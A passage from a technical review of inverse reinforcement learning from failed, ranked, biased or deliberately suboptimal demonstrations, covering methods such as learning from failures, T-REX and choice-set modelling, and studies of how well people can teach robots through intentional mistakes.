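Without the label, the same walk misleads the robot. A literal learner with β = 0.5 expects someone to cross the lawn 38% of the time if the penalty is 1.5 and 12% of the time if it is 3, so seeing the walk raises its probability for the smaller penalty from 50% to 76%. This can lead to a bad choice in another yard, where the robot must take either six paved squares or two squares of grass. Before the walk, with both penalties equally likely, it would expect a reward of −6.5 from crossing the grass and −6 from the paving, and would correctly take the paving. After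 the unlabelled walk it expects −5.72 from crossing, so it crosses and gets 2 less on every trip than it would on the paving.

The label must be precise. If it meant only that the walk was suboptimal, it would fit both candidates, and the robot would learn nothing about the size of the penalty. Even that weak label would rule out a reward of zero everywhere, which no optimal demonstration can do. A stated loss also needs a unit, such as one square of paving. Kim and colleagues fix the overall scale of the rewards for this reason, and their method can use known gaps in performance between demonstrations as extra constraints.

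Most people can't quantify a loss, so researchers have mainly studied simpler labels. The proposals differ in what the person has to do and what information the learner gets.

| What the person does | What the learner is told | What the learner looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Shows what to avoid | This behaviour is bad | A reward function that discourages it |
| Tries the task and fails | This attempt failed | The same, although parts of the attempt may have been right |
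| Gives demonstrations of different quality | Their order from worst to best | A reward function that reproduces the order |
| Acts under a stated bias | Which bias | A reward function that would produce this behaviour in someone with that bias |

### Pushing the learner away from failures

Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL tries to match the feature totals of good demonstrations. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, add a second set of demonstrations, labelled as failures, and make the learner's totals differ from theirs. The reward function then has two sets of weights:

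R(s, a) = (wᴰ + wᶠ) · φ(s, a)

The learner starts with a guess and repeats three steps.

1. It plans with the current weights and works out its own expected feature totals, μᴰ from the starting points of the good demonstrations and μᶠ from those of the failures.
2. It adjusts the first set of weights a little, wᴰ ← wᴰ − α(μᴰ − m̃ᴰ), where m̃ᴰ is the average in the good demonstrations. If the learner walks on more grass than the good demonstrators did, the weight on grass falls.
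3. It sets the other weights directly, wᶠ = (μᶠ − m̃ᶠ)/λ, where m̃ᶠ is the average in the failures. A large λ makes the failures count for little.

If the failed walks cross two squares of grass while the learner currently averages half a square, and λ is 1, then wᶠ for grass is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, which is an extra penalty on grass.

The same formula can give a weight the wrong sign. If the learner currently averages three squares of grass, the formula gives 3 − 2 = +1, a bonus for grass, because walking on even more grass would also make the learner differ from the failures. Only the good demonstrations can show whether the learner should walk on more grass or less. The algorithm starts with a large λ and shrinks it each round, so the good demonstrations dominate at first. Shiarlis and colleagues introduced this schedule to stop the weights from oscillating, but it should also help prevent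 wrong signs.

Failed demonstrations are often partly right. For example, a robot might reach the correct person but bump into someone else on the way. A learner that matches the good demonstrations will also be close to the failures on "reached the correct person", so μᶠ − m̃ᶠ is small for that feature and the failures barely affect its weight. The learner and the failures differ more on collisions, so the failures affect the collision weight much more.

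Shiarlis and colleagues first tested the method in 2016 on a simulated robot that had to reach a target and avoid a moving obstacle. Software produced all the demonstrations, and the failures came from a planner that was rewarded for hitting the obstacle. A learner trained on failures as well as good demonstrations earned more true reward than ordinary IRL, even when the failures also reached the target. When the good demonstrations showed only how to reach the target, the learner avoided the obstacle better than those demonstrations did. Its advantage over ordinary IRL remained even when the good demonstrations covered 2,000 starting points and the failures only five.

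Shiarlis and colleagues' last test used demonstrations of a telepresence robot, which carries a screen and camera for someone who is elsewhere. An expert drove it towards a person 47 times while politely avoiding someone else. For safety, the 59 failures were recorded in a simulator, where the driver deliberately broke social norms by running into people, following them or standing next to them. The paper doesn't say who this driver was or what instructions they had.

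Nobody knew the true reward function for polite driving, so Shiarlis and colleagues ran ordinary IRL on each set of drives and treated the two resulting reward functions as the truth. They then generated new demonstrations from those functions and tested the learners on them. The learner that used failures scored substantially higher on the "polite" reward function and about the same on the "rude" one. This shows that the algorithm can handle realistic data, but no robot drove among people with the learned reward function.

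In *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Li and Zhang added failures to Bayesian IRL as half-space constraints on the reward weights, the same kind of constraint that an optimal choice gives. More recently, in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, Wu and Cao (2025) trained a network to measure how much an agent's behaviour differs from failures and used that difference as a reward. Their agent performed about as well as agents trained with existing methods.

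Sometimes a learner can identify bad runs without anyone performing them. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that the learner already knows what the person is trying to minimize, such as distance, but not which areas are forbidden. If the person walks four squares when two would have been enough, the shorter route must contain something forbidden. The software searches for routes that are better than the demonstrated one by that measure and labels them unsafe. This can teach the robot to avoid the lawn but not the gravel drive, because no shorter route to the kitchen crosses the gravel. To teach the robot about gravel, someone still has to walk on it or tell the robot about it.

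### Failed attempts and staged ones

Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodic imitation*, use negative demonstrations in a simpler way, by subtraction. Their learner infers how much time to spend in each part of the state space, which takes the place of a reward function. It describes each demonstration j by a list of coefficients cⱼ that record where the demonstration spent its time, and combines them:

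φ = Σ wⱼ cⱼ

The weight wⱼ is positive for a good demonstration and negative for a bad one. For example, suppose a good demonstration spends 50% of its time near the target, 20% near an obstacle and 30% elsewhere, while a bad one spends 80% near the obstacle and 20% elsewhere. With equal weights, subtraction leaves 50 for the target, −60 for the obstacle and 10 for everywhere else. A controller then moves the robot so that its time matches this pattern as closely as possible. ("Ergodic" refers to this match between time spent and a target distribution.)

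The human data came from 24 novices who tried to swing up a pole on a simulated cart and balance it. Each made 90 attempts of 30 seconds. Kalinowska and colleagues took the good demonstrations from each person's best attempts in the last third and the bad ones from unintentional failures in the first third.

The learner used three successes and three failures from each person. The resulting controllers kept the pole up longer than the novices had, and longer than controllers that learned only from successes (p < 0.001 for both). Kalinowska and colleagues describe this as a comparison between equal amounts of data, but the successes-only example they show uses just three demonstrations, so some of the gain may come from having twice as many. In another example, a controller that learned from three failures alone balanced the pole about 20 seconds into the trial.

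A second task, in which a simulated robot arm had to wipe a table without touching an object on it, gives a fairer comparison. Five good demonstrations produced a controller that sometimes hit the object, and two bad ones produced a controller that rarely hit it but left much of the table dirty. Three good and two bad demonstrations produced one that never hit the object in ten trials and wiped the whole table in at least half of them. The bad demonstrations were about half as long as the good ones, so the mixed set took less time to record. The researchers recorded these demonstrations themselves, controlling the arm with a keyboard.

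Someone staging a failure can isolate one mistake, for example by circling the object to mark the area to avoid. A genuine failure shows what goes wrong in practice, but it may not show which part of the attempt was at fault. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes a method published by Grollman and Billard in 2011 as requiring someone to sort failed attempts by hand into those that overshot the goal and those that undershot it.

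### Learning from an order

Brown and colleagues' own method, T-REX, replaces the labels "good" and "bad" with a ranking. It looks for a reward function that gives higher totals to better demonstrations. If R(τ) is the total reward of demonstration τ, the model's probability that τⱼ is better than τᵢ is

P(τⱼ better than τᵢ) = exp R(τⱼ) / (exp R(τᵢ) + exp R(τⱼ))

The learner adjusts a neural network to minimise the sum of −ln P over all pairs with a known order. Reward totals of 3 and 1 give the correct order a probability of 88%, for a loss of 0.13. Equal totals give 50%, for a loss of 0.69, so a reward function that is zero everywhere does badly on every pair. To get more training data from a few demonstrations, T-REX mostly compares short clips cut from them, although a clip from a better demonstration isn't always the better clip.

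A learner can use a ranking to extrapolate beyond the best demonstration. Suppose three equally long walks cross four, two and one squares of grass, and the person ranks them in that order from worst to best. Maximum-entropy IRL would match their average of about 2.3 squares. A learner that gives grass a constant weight and uses the ranking would conclude that less grass is better and avoid grass altogether, which nobody demonstrated. However, the ranking would also fit a person who thinks one square of grass is ideal, so extrapolating works only if the trend continues beyond the demonstrations.

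Brown and colleagues tested this in 2019 on eight Atari video games. The demonstrations, ranked by true score, came from a game-playing program at 12 stages of its training. T-REX learned a reward function from their screen images, with the score hidden, and used it to train a new player.

| Game | Best demonstration | Player trained with T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
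| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

The new player beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. The highest score, in Q*bert, is the least convincing evidence of good reward inference, because the learned reward function predicted the true scores poorly and the player had learned to lure an enemy off the edge repeatedly, a trick that no demonstration contained. In Pong, the learned reward function favoured long, close games.

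They also used recordings of novice human players in five games, again ranked by true score. The trained player clearly beat the best human demonstration in three of the games but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman. The novices were just playing and did not deliberately produce a series of demonstrations from bad to good.

People may find it hard to rank the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues asked online workers to watch pairs of the program's games and choose the better one, with six judgements per pair. After ties and "not sure" answers were removed, the majority choice was right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, the trained player beat the demonstrations in five of the eight games. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX still worked when up to about 15% of pairs were in the wrong order.

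A learner might not need anyone to rank the demonstrations. For the simulated walking and running robots, Brown and colleagues ranked demonstrations by how late in training the program had produced them, assuming that later ones were better. In most cases, this worked about as well as the true ranking. A robot could similarly watch a beginner practise and treat each attempt as slightly better than the last, without asking the person to do anything badly.

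A deliberately graded series would have an advantage over a beginner's progress because the person could change one thing at a time. If each better walk crosses less grass but is also longer, the ranking can't show which difference matters. The person could avoid this problem by keeping the length fixed and varying only the grass. Brown and colleagues didn't ask people for such a series in any of their tests.

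Later work has found limits to ranking. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) compared T-REX with its own method using only the worst 60% to 90% of a set of demonstrations. On the simplest task, balancing a pole, both methods still beat the best demonstration. On most of the other tasks, the newer method tended to perform better, though T-REX did exceptionally well on one running robot. The newer method also learned to play a spacecraft-landing game from human demonstrations, which the other imitation methods tested apparently could not do.

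Kim and colleagues object to rankings on theoretical grounds. They construct sets of demonstrations that are arbitrarily close to optimal, yet from which a ranking method still infers a reward function that is wrong by a fixed amount. Rankings also provide no information about demonstrators who are equally good overall but skilled at different parts of the task. Stating how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal can still be informative in that case, because it doesn't require one to be better than another.

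### When the label is missing

Robots often learn from recordings that nobody has labelled or ranked. Standard IRL then treats bad demonstrations like any others and, as Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, point out, ends up with an average of good and bad behaviour. Their method estimates each demonstrator's faults along with the shared reward function. It models person i as

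πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(βᵢ Q(s, a)), with Q computed for the reward (θ + εᵢ) · f(s, a)

Here f is the vector of features, θ is the vector of true weights, εᵢ is the error in what person i appears to want, and βᵢ is how precisely that person chooses. People who choose more precisely have more influence on the method's updates to θ.

This cannot fully replace a label. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true θ is among the best-fitting answers, but others fit equally well. If everyone crosses the lawn, "grass is fine" fits as well as "grass is bad and everyone makes the same error". Someone who deliberately crosses it every time also looks precise, so the learner has no reason to suspect an error unless other people walk around it.

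*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) handles unlabelled mistakes by adjusting the demonstrated actions until a simple policy explains their overall trend. If someone playing air hockey keeps aiming for the puck and sometimes misses, the robot infers that it should hit the puck. This suits accidental mistakes, which scatter around what the person meant to do. Deliberate failures don't scatter this way, so if someone misses the puck the same way every time to show what not to do, the simplest explanation is that the robot should miss it too. A deliberately bad demonstration therefore needs a label even more than an accidental one.

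### Showing people a robot's mistakes

Teachers also show human pupils wrong answers and have them explain and then correct the errors. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried this with people learning how a robot behaves. The study reversed the usual roles, since the people had to infer the reward function behind the robot's behaviour.

In the study, 39 online participants learned about a simulated taxi that avoided mud and visited charging stations, and about another robot that could ride a skateboard. Between demonstrations of correct behaviour, 14 people predicted the robot's route in new situations, 13 predicted it and explained their reasoning, and 12 saw a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it. The wrong routes were mainly the most common wrong answers from an earlier study.

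The type of exercise had no significant effect on the number of correct predictions, either immediately (p = 0.53) or 24 to 36 hours later (p = 0.87), when 30 people returned. Both groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the two tests, while the group that only made predictions got slightly worse. Narayan takes this as a sign that erroneous examples and explanations help people remember, but the difference was not significant either (p = 0.59). Because everyone who saw wrong routes also wrote explanations, the study couldn't isolate the effect of the wrong routes. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

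The results therefore give little support for teaching people with errors, and they are even weaker evidence about robots. For example, an IRL algorithm doesn't forget overnight what it has learned. Narayan's way of choosing the errors could still apply to robots, though. A robot would probably learn most from a negative demonstration of something it was otherwise likely to do.

### Asking someone to act with a bias

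Chan and colleagues suggested in 2021 that people could learn to demonstrate with a bias, for instance by acting short-sightedly. The person wouldn't have to judge how bad a demonstration was or put several in order. They would follow a rule for choosing actions, and the learner would build the same rule into its model:

P(D | R, h) = Π P_h(a | s, R)

Here h is the stated rule, such as "look only five steps ahead", and P_h is the probability that someone following the rule takes action a when the reward function is R. The learner then uses Bayes' rule as usual.

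Suppose the robot is trying to learn whether the extra penalty for grass is 0 or 0.5. An optimal walker crosses the lawn in both cases, for a reward of −2 or −3, because going round gives −4. Now the robot asks the person to compare only the first square of each route and then follow the route they chose. Someone who minds grass even slightly takes the paving, and someone who doesn't mind it picks a route at random. If the person takes the paving, the probability of a penalty rises from 50% to 67%. If they step onto the grass, there is certainly no penalty. Someone with a penalty of 0.5 gives up 1 unit of reward to provide this information.

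The case for such training depends on four premises:

1. Some biases make behaviour depend more on the reward function than optimal behaviour does.
2. People can produce the chosen bias on request, at roughly the intended strength.
3. The learner knows which bias is in play.
4. The information is worth the lost reward and the effort of training, and the person couldn't give it more easily in another way.

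Chan and colleagues' proofs and simulations support the first premise, for some biases at some strengths.

Instructions seem to make the third premise much easier to satisfy. A robot that watches people with natural biases has to guess those biases, while a robot that has asked for short-sighted behaviour knows which bias to expect. But it can't be sure the person followed the instruction. In the example, a person with a penalty of 0.5 might forget the instruction and cross the lawn as usual, and the robot would then be certain that grass is harmless. If the person follows the instruction but the robot assumes they are walking optimally, it will infer from the paved route that the penalty is at least 1.

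People also keep the biases they already have. A driver who has learned to look only a few seconds ahead may still be too optimistic about gaps in traffic. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, the learner often inferred the reward well without knowing the exact strength of a bias, but each simulated person had only one bias.

The fourth premise has received the least attention. In the grass example, the person could instead step once onto grass and once onto paving and rank the two steps, which would answer the question without any training. Acting with a bias makes more sense when the person can't say which of two demonstrations is better but can still follow a rule. Acting with a bias can also be dangerous. For example, a short-sighted driver would have to give such demonstrations in a simulator, as Shiarlis and colleagues' driver did.

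Chan and colleagues called for user studies on how to use the idea. No study that trains people to demonstrate with a chosen bias appears to have been published since. In a related experiment, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) used a real robot arm to compare three ways of asking for corrective demonstrations: giving no guidance, first showing what the robot had learned so far, and explaining in words which feature it was unsure about. Participants gave three demonstrations per task, and the researchers measured how well maximum-entropy IRL could recover the reward from them. The explanations guided what people demonstrated, but nobody had to plan badly on purpose, so the experiment doesn't test whether people could do so reliably.

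## Why acting suboptimally on purpose is hard for people

A person can teach the robot that gravel is harmless just by taking one step onto the drive and one step back. But to choose this detour, they have to know that gravel doesn't bother them, realise that the robot is unsure about it, think of making the detour, and predict what the robot will infer from it. Then they have to walk it without a misleading stumble, and behave consistently enough over many walks to fit the robot's model of them.

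Researchers have tested some of these abilities by watching people teach, but the evidence for others is indirect because it comes from tasks in which nobody was teaching.

| What the person has to do | Evidence on how well people manage |
|---|---|
| Know their own reward function | Indirect |
| Know what the learner believes and can perceive | Direct |
| Predict what the learner will infer | Mostly indirect |
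| Plan a demonstration that conveys the information | Direct, from small games and simple robot tasks |
| Carry out the plan | Direct for awkward controls, indirect for habits |
| Behave as consistently as the learner's model assumes | Direct for people told to teach, who vary a lot; indirect for random choices |

### Knowing one's own reward

Experiments rarely test whether people know their own reward function, because the researchers usually supply one. Ho and colleagues told their demonstrators which coloured tiles were safe. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues also gave people reward functions to act on in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). They concede that their method assumes researchers can "incept" a reward function into a person's head.

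Abbeel and Ng could drive well without being able to put numbers on their preferences. People may need those numbers to choose a demonstration deliberately, though not to give an ordinary one. Suppose every square carries a penalty of 1 and someone's true extra penalty for grass is 3, so that crossing two squares of lawn is as bad as walking over eight paved squares. To teach the robot this, they should demonstrate a choice close to that break-even point. If they wrongly believe that their extra penalty is 5, they might deliberately go round the lawn even when that takes 11 paved squares. A robot that trusts the choice infers that the extra penalty is at least 4.5, which rules out the true value.

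### Misjudging what the learner knows

*Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) measured how well novice teachers judge what a robot has learned. The robots learned movements rather than reward functions, but the teachers faced the same problem of deciding what to show next.

In the first experiment, 30 people guided a small robot arm through a maze by hand. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone, and people could give as many demonstrations as they thought it needed. Without feedback they tended to give too few, and only seven of them taught the robot reasonably well. When they could see which of 140 starting points the robot could already reach the goal from, everyone taught it to succeed from nearly all of them. They could evidently guide the arm well enough, so their main difficulty was probably knowing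 which starting points the robot still couldn't handle. Practice may also have helped, because everyone tried every condition.

In the second experiment, 36 workers at a plant nursery taught a larger robot arm to pick plants from a tray with 100 places. Each of four groups saw different test runs by the robot.

| Test runs during teaching | Demonstrations that added little | Places the robot still couldn't handle |
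|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 499 |
| A repeat of the last demonstration | 51 | 619 |
| Runs that the person chose | 39 | 485 |
| Five fixed runs, at the corners and centre | 6 | 827 |

These are totals for each group. People who chose their own tests taught barely more efficiently than people who saw none, which suggests that they didn't know how to find the gaps in the robot's knowledge. People who saw the fixed tests gave almost no redundant demonstrations, but they left the most places uncovered. Sena and Howard divide the share of the task learned by the number of demonstrations. The group with fixed tests scored 24% on this measure, and the other groups scored 13% to 15%. However, the measure favours people who stop early, even though a nursery would presumably prefer a robot that can empty the tray.

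People misjudge human learners as well. In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) gave adults a simple teaching task. The teachers were confident they had taught well, but their learners failed. The researchers used a formal model of a rational teacher to find out why. The teachers had chosen good examples but overlooked explanations that a beginner would find plausible. In the same way, someone might show the robot that gravel is harmless without realising that the robot must also rule out the possibility that gravel is harmless only in dry weather.

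This suggests that people may reason quite well about what an example will convey and still fail because they start from the wrong list of possibilities. It is only indirect evidence about how they would predict a robot's inferences. Teaching a robot adds another difficulty, because the teacher may not know how many layers of reasoning to expect from it. For example, to predict what a pragmatic robot will conclude from a walk along the pavement, the person has to work out what the robot would expect them to show it if grass were allowed. None of these experiments measured how far people can follow such a chain of reasoning when they teach a machine.

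### When teacher and learner see different things

A robot may also perceive the yard differently from the person. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, studied this with a game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a character around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. The learner saw the objects' shapes and colours but not their values. The teacher saw the values, and after each of ten rounds either typed a message or replayed the round while the learner watched. In half the conditions, the teacher also saw the shapes and colours.

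The average final scores of the 164 pairs were:

| What the teacher saw | Messages | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Values, shapes and colours | 100 | 98 |
| Values only | 59 | 105 |

People who played alone averaged 59, so messages barely helped when the teacher couldn't see what the learner saw. These teachers couldn't write "pink circles are good", so they fell back on remarks such as "top left corner is the best", which were of little use in the next round. Demonstrations worked about equally well whether or not the teacher could see what the learner saw. But they were somewhat ambiguous, because a learner who watches someone collect a pink circle can't tell whether its color, its shape or the combination makes it valuable.

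The teachers could have reduced this ambiguity by playing badly. Their own points didn't count, but the learner could see them. Collecting a single object would have shown its exact value, whereas collecting objects worth 9, 8 and 3 showed only that they totaled 20. Yet most teachers played for the highest score. Their scores did not differ detectably from those of people who played alone and could see the values (p = 0.35), and Sumers and colleagues found no clear strategy in the rounds where teachers scored less.

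This is some of the most direct evidence against expecting deliberately suboptimal demonstrations, because these teachers had a reason to give them and would have lost nothing by doing so. Unequal perception can't be the whole explanation, since teachers who saw everything behaved the same way. The time limit may have contributed. Ho and colleagues' demonstrators did change their behaviour to teach, but they had no time limit and had first spent eight rounds as learners.

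Optimal play also suits a teacher who knows little about the learner, because the teacher doesn't have to guess what the learner sees. A special signal works only if the learner can perceive it.

### Habits and awkward controls

Someone who has planned an unusual demonstration still has to act against habit. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (2023) describes a 2019 experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned to press one of four keys for each of four signals. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the signals. The heavily practised group pressed the old keys more often when people had to respond quickly, but the groups didn't differ when people had more than 600 milliseconds. *The evaluation of devaluation*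 (2026) describes another study in which heavily trained people took longer to give the new response even when they got it right.

*Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) found this pattern when people had to switch keys, but when an outcome lost its value and people had to stop responding for it, habitual responses became more common the more time they had.

If these results carry over to demonstrations, an experienced driver who tries to brake late on purpose may not have time to override the habit of braking earlier, while a person walking through a yard has plenty of time to override a habit. The evidence is indirect, since pressing the wrong key is different from giving a planned bad demonstration.

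People also can't suppress some adjustments to their movements. In one common task, a cursor always moves at a fixed angle to the target, whatever the person does. *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation* (2025) explains that participants know this and are told to aim straight at the target, so any shift in their movements must be unintentional. According to *Automatic, But Not Autonomous* (2026), people cannot control this kind of adaptation even if they try. Someone steering a robot arm that pulls slightly to one side might therefore drift without noticing.

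Controls can also add noise. In 2022, Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to teach an algorithm five reward functions in a grid world. For each function, people gave five demonstrations and chose the better of two paths five times. During demonstrations, the controls were slippery, so the character didn't always move as intended. People compared paths almost perfectly but demonstrated less reliably. The algorithm inferred the rewards from demonstrations better when it used a value of β fitted to each person's other demonstrations than when it assumed β = 1. Nobody demonstrated with ordinary controls, so we can't tell how much of the noise came from the slipperiness, and the sample was very small.

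### Choosing at random on request

A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator predicts mistakes at particular rates. With β = 0.5 and an extra penalty of 3 for grass, it predicts that the person will cross the lawn on 12% of walks. Someone who wanted to convey this penalty through their mistakes would have to match that rate. If they crossed on 25% of walks, the learner would eventually infer a penalty of 2.1, and if they crossed on 5%, it would infer 3.9.

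People are poor at producing random sequences on request. In *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum* (2024), Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues asked 20 people to name random heights of British men or women. They repeated the previous height only 1.5% of the time, compared with 4.3% when their answers were shuffled. With repeats removed, they moved to a neighbouring height 22% of the time, compared with 7% after shuffling. *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* (2016) reports that people imagining coin tosses alternate too often and balance heads and tails too evenly. *The role of the working memory storage component* (2024) reports that people judge series that alternate 60% to 70% of the time to be more random than series with the true rate of 50%, so they may not notice that they alternate too often.

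These flaws may matter less for teaching. A Boltzmann learner infers the same thing from one lawn crossing in eight walks whichever day the crossing falls on. The demonstrator therefore only has to get the overall rate right, and Castillo and colleagues found that most people could change their overall distribution when asked. They named middling heights more often when they were supposed to follow the real distribution than when every height was supposed to be equally likely. Spacing mistakes too evenly could also help, because a truly random walker who crosses 12% of the time wouldn't cross at all in about 28% of ten-walk series, and a learner would infer too high a penalty from those series.

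The harder part is knowing how often to make each mistake. The right rate depends on the learner's β and on how much reward the mistake loses, so it differs at every fork. The studies of random sequences didn't ask people to make mistakes that lost reward, or to adjust how often they made them according to the size of the loss.

### Time, damage and reluctance

Some people who could give a deliberately bad demonstration may decide it isn't worth the effort, because finding out what the robot still needs takes time. Sena and Howard's plant-picking robot took about 25 seconds per run, so testing all 100 places would have taken around 42 minutes, while each teaching session lasted at most 15 minutes. Even the five fixed tests took about two minutes after every demonstration, which may be why the group given those tests left so many places uncovered.

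Bad demonstrations can also cause damage. In 2018, Osa and colleagues described powerful robot arms as dangerous enough that employees needed special training to work near them, though lighter, safer arms were already changing this. Shiarlis and colleagues recorded their demonstrations of rude driving in a simulator to avoid such danger. But someone has to build the simulator, and its controls may differ from the robot's.

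People may also dislike performing badly. *Taking the chance!* (2022) reviews experiments in which people were slower to give a response when it was labelled as violating a rule than when the same response was labelled as inverting it. However, *Performance Monitoring and Correct Response Significance in Conscientious Individuals* (2019) did not find this effect. Some of its participants had mentally merged the two instructions into one, and being told to break the rule may have made breaking it feel like obedience. Either way, a slightly slower keypress is weak evidence about whether someone would deliberately spill coffee to teach a robot.

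People sometimes play badly on purpose to learn something themselves. In *Active disambiguation guides inferring controllability and cause in social interactions* (2025), participants made obvious mistakes in simple games to see how the feedback changed. To get enough of these mistakes, the researchers hinted that people could change how they played, and paid them for accurate ratings instead of good play. Sumers and colleagues' teachers could also play badly without penalty, but apparently no one suggested that they try it.

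### When a slip looks like a signal

Suppose the person minds gravel as much as grass. On the way to the kitchen door with their arms full of shopping, they step onto the drive by mistake and then step back. This is the same walk as the deliberate detour, so a literal robot draws the same conclusion from it. How strong that conclusion is depends on the β that the robot assumes:

| Assumed β | Probability that gravel is harmless, after one step | Robot's route to the garage |
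|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | Paving |
| 0.5 | 78% | Gravel |
| 2 | 99.7% | Gravel |

Taking the gravel loses this person 6 on every trip. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that when someone makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. When someone chooses optimally, no other reward function explains the choice better than the true one, whatever β the learner assumes. They therefore advise designers who are unsure to assume too little rationality rather than too much. In their simulations, underestimates did less harm.

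But a robot that assumes β = 0.1 would also take the paving after a deliberate detour, because the assumption that protects it from slips also makes it almost ignore signals.

Expecting a teacher doesn't solve this. Imagine a pragmatic robot that thinks anyone might slip onto the gravel on 5% of walks, and that people who don't mind gravel also step on it deliberately on half of their other walks. After one stray step, its probability for harmless gravel is

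0.525 / (0.525 + 0.05) = 91%

Each later walk without gravel halves the odds. The robot takes the gravel as long as the probability is above two thirds, so the person needs three walks without gravel to undo one slip.

A robot could look for other signs that an error was deliberate. Psychologists face a similar problem with people who fake poor results on tests of mental ability. *A Computerized Test of Design Fluency* (2016) reports that a simple reaction-time test identified 83% of people who were faking, with no false positives. On a more complex drawing task, a criterion with a 5% false positive rate identified only 26.9% of the fakers. *A Laboratory Word Memory Test Analogue Differentiates Intentional Feigning from True Responding* (2019) found that fakers responded more slowly overall, and that their brain responses to deliberate errors differed from honest people's responses to real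 mistakes. Unlike fakers, who try to hide what they are doing, a teacher can pause or exaggerate to make the error obvious.

A teacher can also state their intention in advance. Sena and Howard could recognise ten demonstrations as slips because each person had pointed to one plant and then picked another. The person in the yard could tell the robot that the next detour is deliberate. But then they might also be able to tell it that gravel is harmless, unless they and the robot perceive gravel so differently that words don't help.

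### Allowing for limited demonstrators

Designers can also make the learner account for what people can't do. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the example of someone who wants a robot arm to carry coffee upright but can't control it well enough, so their best attempt spills three quarters of the cup. A robot that assumes they could have guided the arm through any motion it can make infers that they wanted to spill coffee.

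The mistake is in the choice set, the demonstrations that the robot thinks the person could have given. The robot applies the Boltzmann rule to whole demonstrations and compares the one it saw only with the others in this set. Suppose the robot initially thinks the person is equally likely to like or dislike spills, with β = 1 and each spilled quarter of a cup worth +1 if the person likes spills and −1 if not.

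| Amounts the robot thinks the person could have spilled | Probability that the person dislikes spills |
|---|---|
| Anything from none to all, in quarters | 12% |
| Three quarters or all | 73% |
| Only three quarters | 50% |

With the second choice set, the robot recognizes that the person avoided something worse. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, if the person is perfectly rational, a robot that assumes the person had too many choices can become certain of the wrong reward function, while one that assumes too few at worst learns nothing.

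Waiting for people to reveal their limits takes too long. Even someone who can only tilt the cup or turn it over has, when β is 5, at most a 29% chance of turning it over in 50 demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot instead generates alternatives by adding small errors to a demonstration, or by working out what would have happened if the person had given fewer commands or changed them less often. It assumes the person could have done these similar or simpler things, but nothing more skilful.

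In 2020, ten students tested the method by steering a seven-jointed arm with a two-way joystick. The controls stopped them from demonstrating what they wanted because, for example, moving a cup across the table also tilted the cup. The method inferred the intended rewards more accurately than ordinary Bayesian IRL or a version that considered only small errors, and the students preferred it.

The method relies on people doing their best, as all of these students were. It works better for a limitation that affects every attempt than for an occasional slip. In the yard, walking straight to the kitchen is simpler than stepping onto the gravel and back, so the straight walk stays in the choice set and the robot would still treat the stray step as a preference. The robot could go further and assume the person couldn't avoid the gravel. Its belief would then stay at 50% and it would take the paving,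 which is right if the person slipped but wrong if they were trying to teach it something.

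## Guiding and training people to demonstrate

Jonnavittula and Losey's robot accounts for what people can't demonstrate. Researchers have also worked on helping people demonstrate better. They have given people written instructions on how to teach, had robots show what they were uncertain about, and trained people until they could teach well without help.

### Telling people how to teach

Cakmak and Lopes turned the idea behind their teaching algorithm into a few sentences of advice and tested it in 2012 on 80 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants read that a robot was going to another planet and that they had to teach it to find its way around. Each person worked on one of the four tasks already given to the algorithm, and for each task 10 people got the advice and 10 didn't. The instructions stated the reward function in words, for example that dark ground used ten times as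 much battery energy.

When someone clicked on a square, the software drew an optimal path from there to the goal, and the person could submit that path or try another square. People chose only where to start, so they couldn't make a mistake or take a worse route on purpose. In tasks 1 and 2 they gave one demonstration, and in tasks 3 and 4 they gave as many as they thought the robot needed. Each person earned 25 cents, with a $4 prize for whoever trained the best learner with the fewest examples.

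The unguided group read only that they should choose the most informative paths. The guided group read that an informative path lets the robot see every type of terrain and shows which way to go where there are several reasonable options. They also read that a path is more informative when other routes from around the same place are also good than when the alternatives are obviously bad. This guidance was the break-even idea without the mathematics, and its wording was the same for all four tasks.

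| Task | Optimal teachers, unguided | Optimal teachers, guided | Candidates left, unguided | Candidates left, guided | Candidates left, algorithm | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: both kinds of ground cost the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 34% | 31% | 16% | 17% |
| 2: dark ground costs more | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% | 44% |
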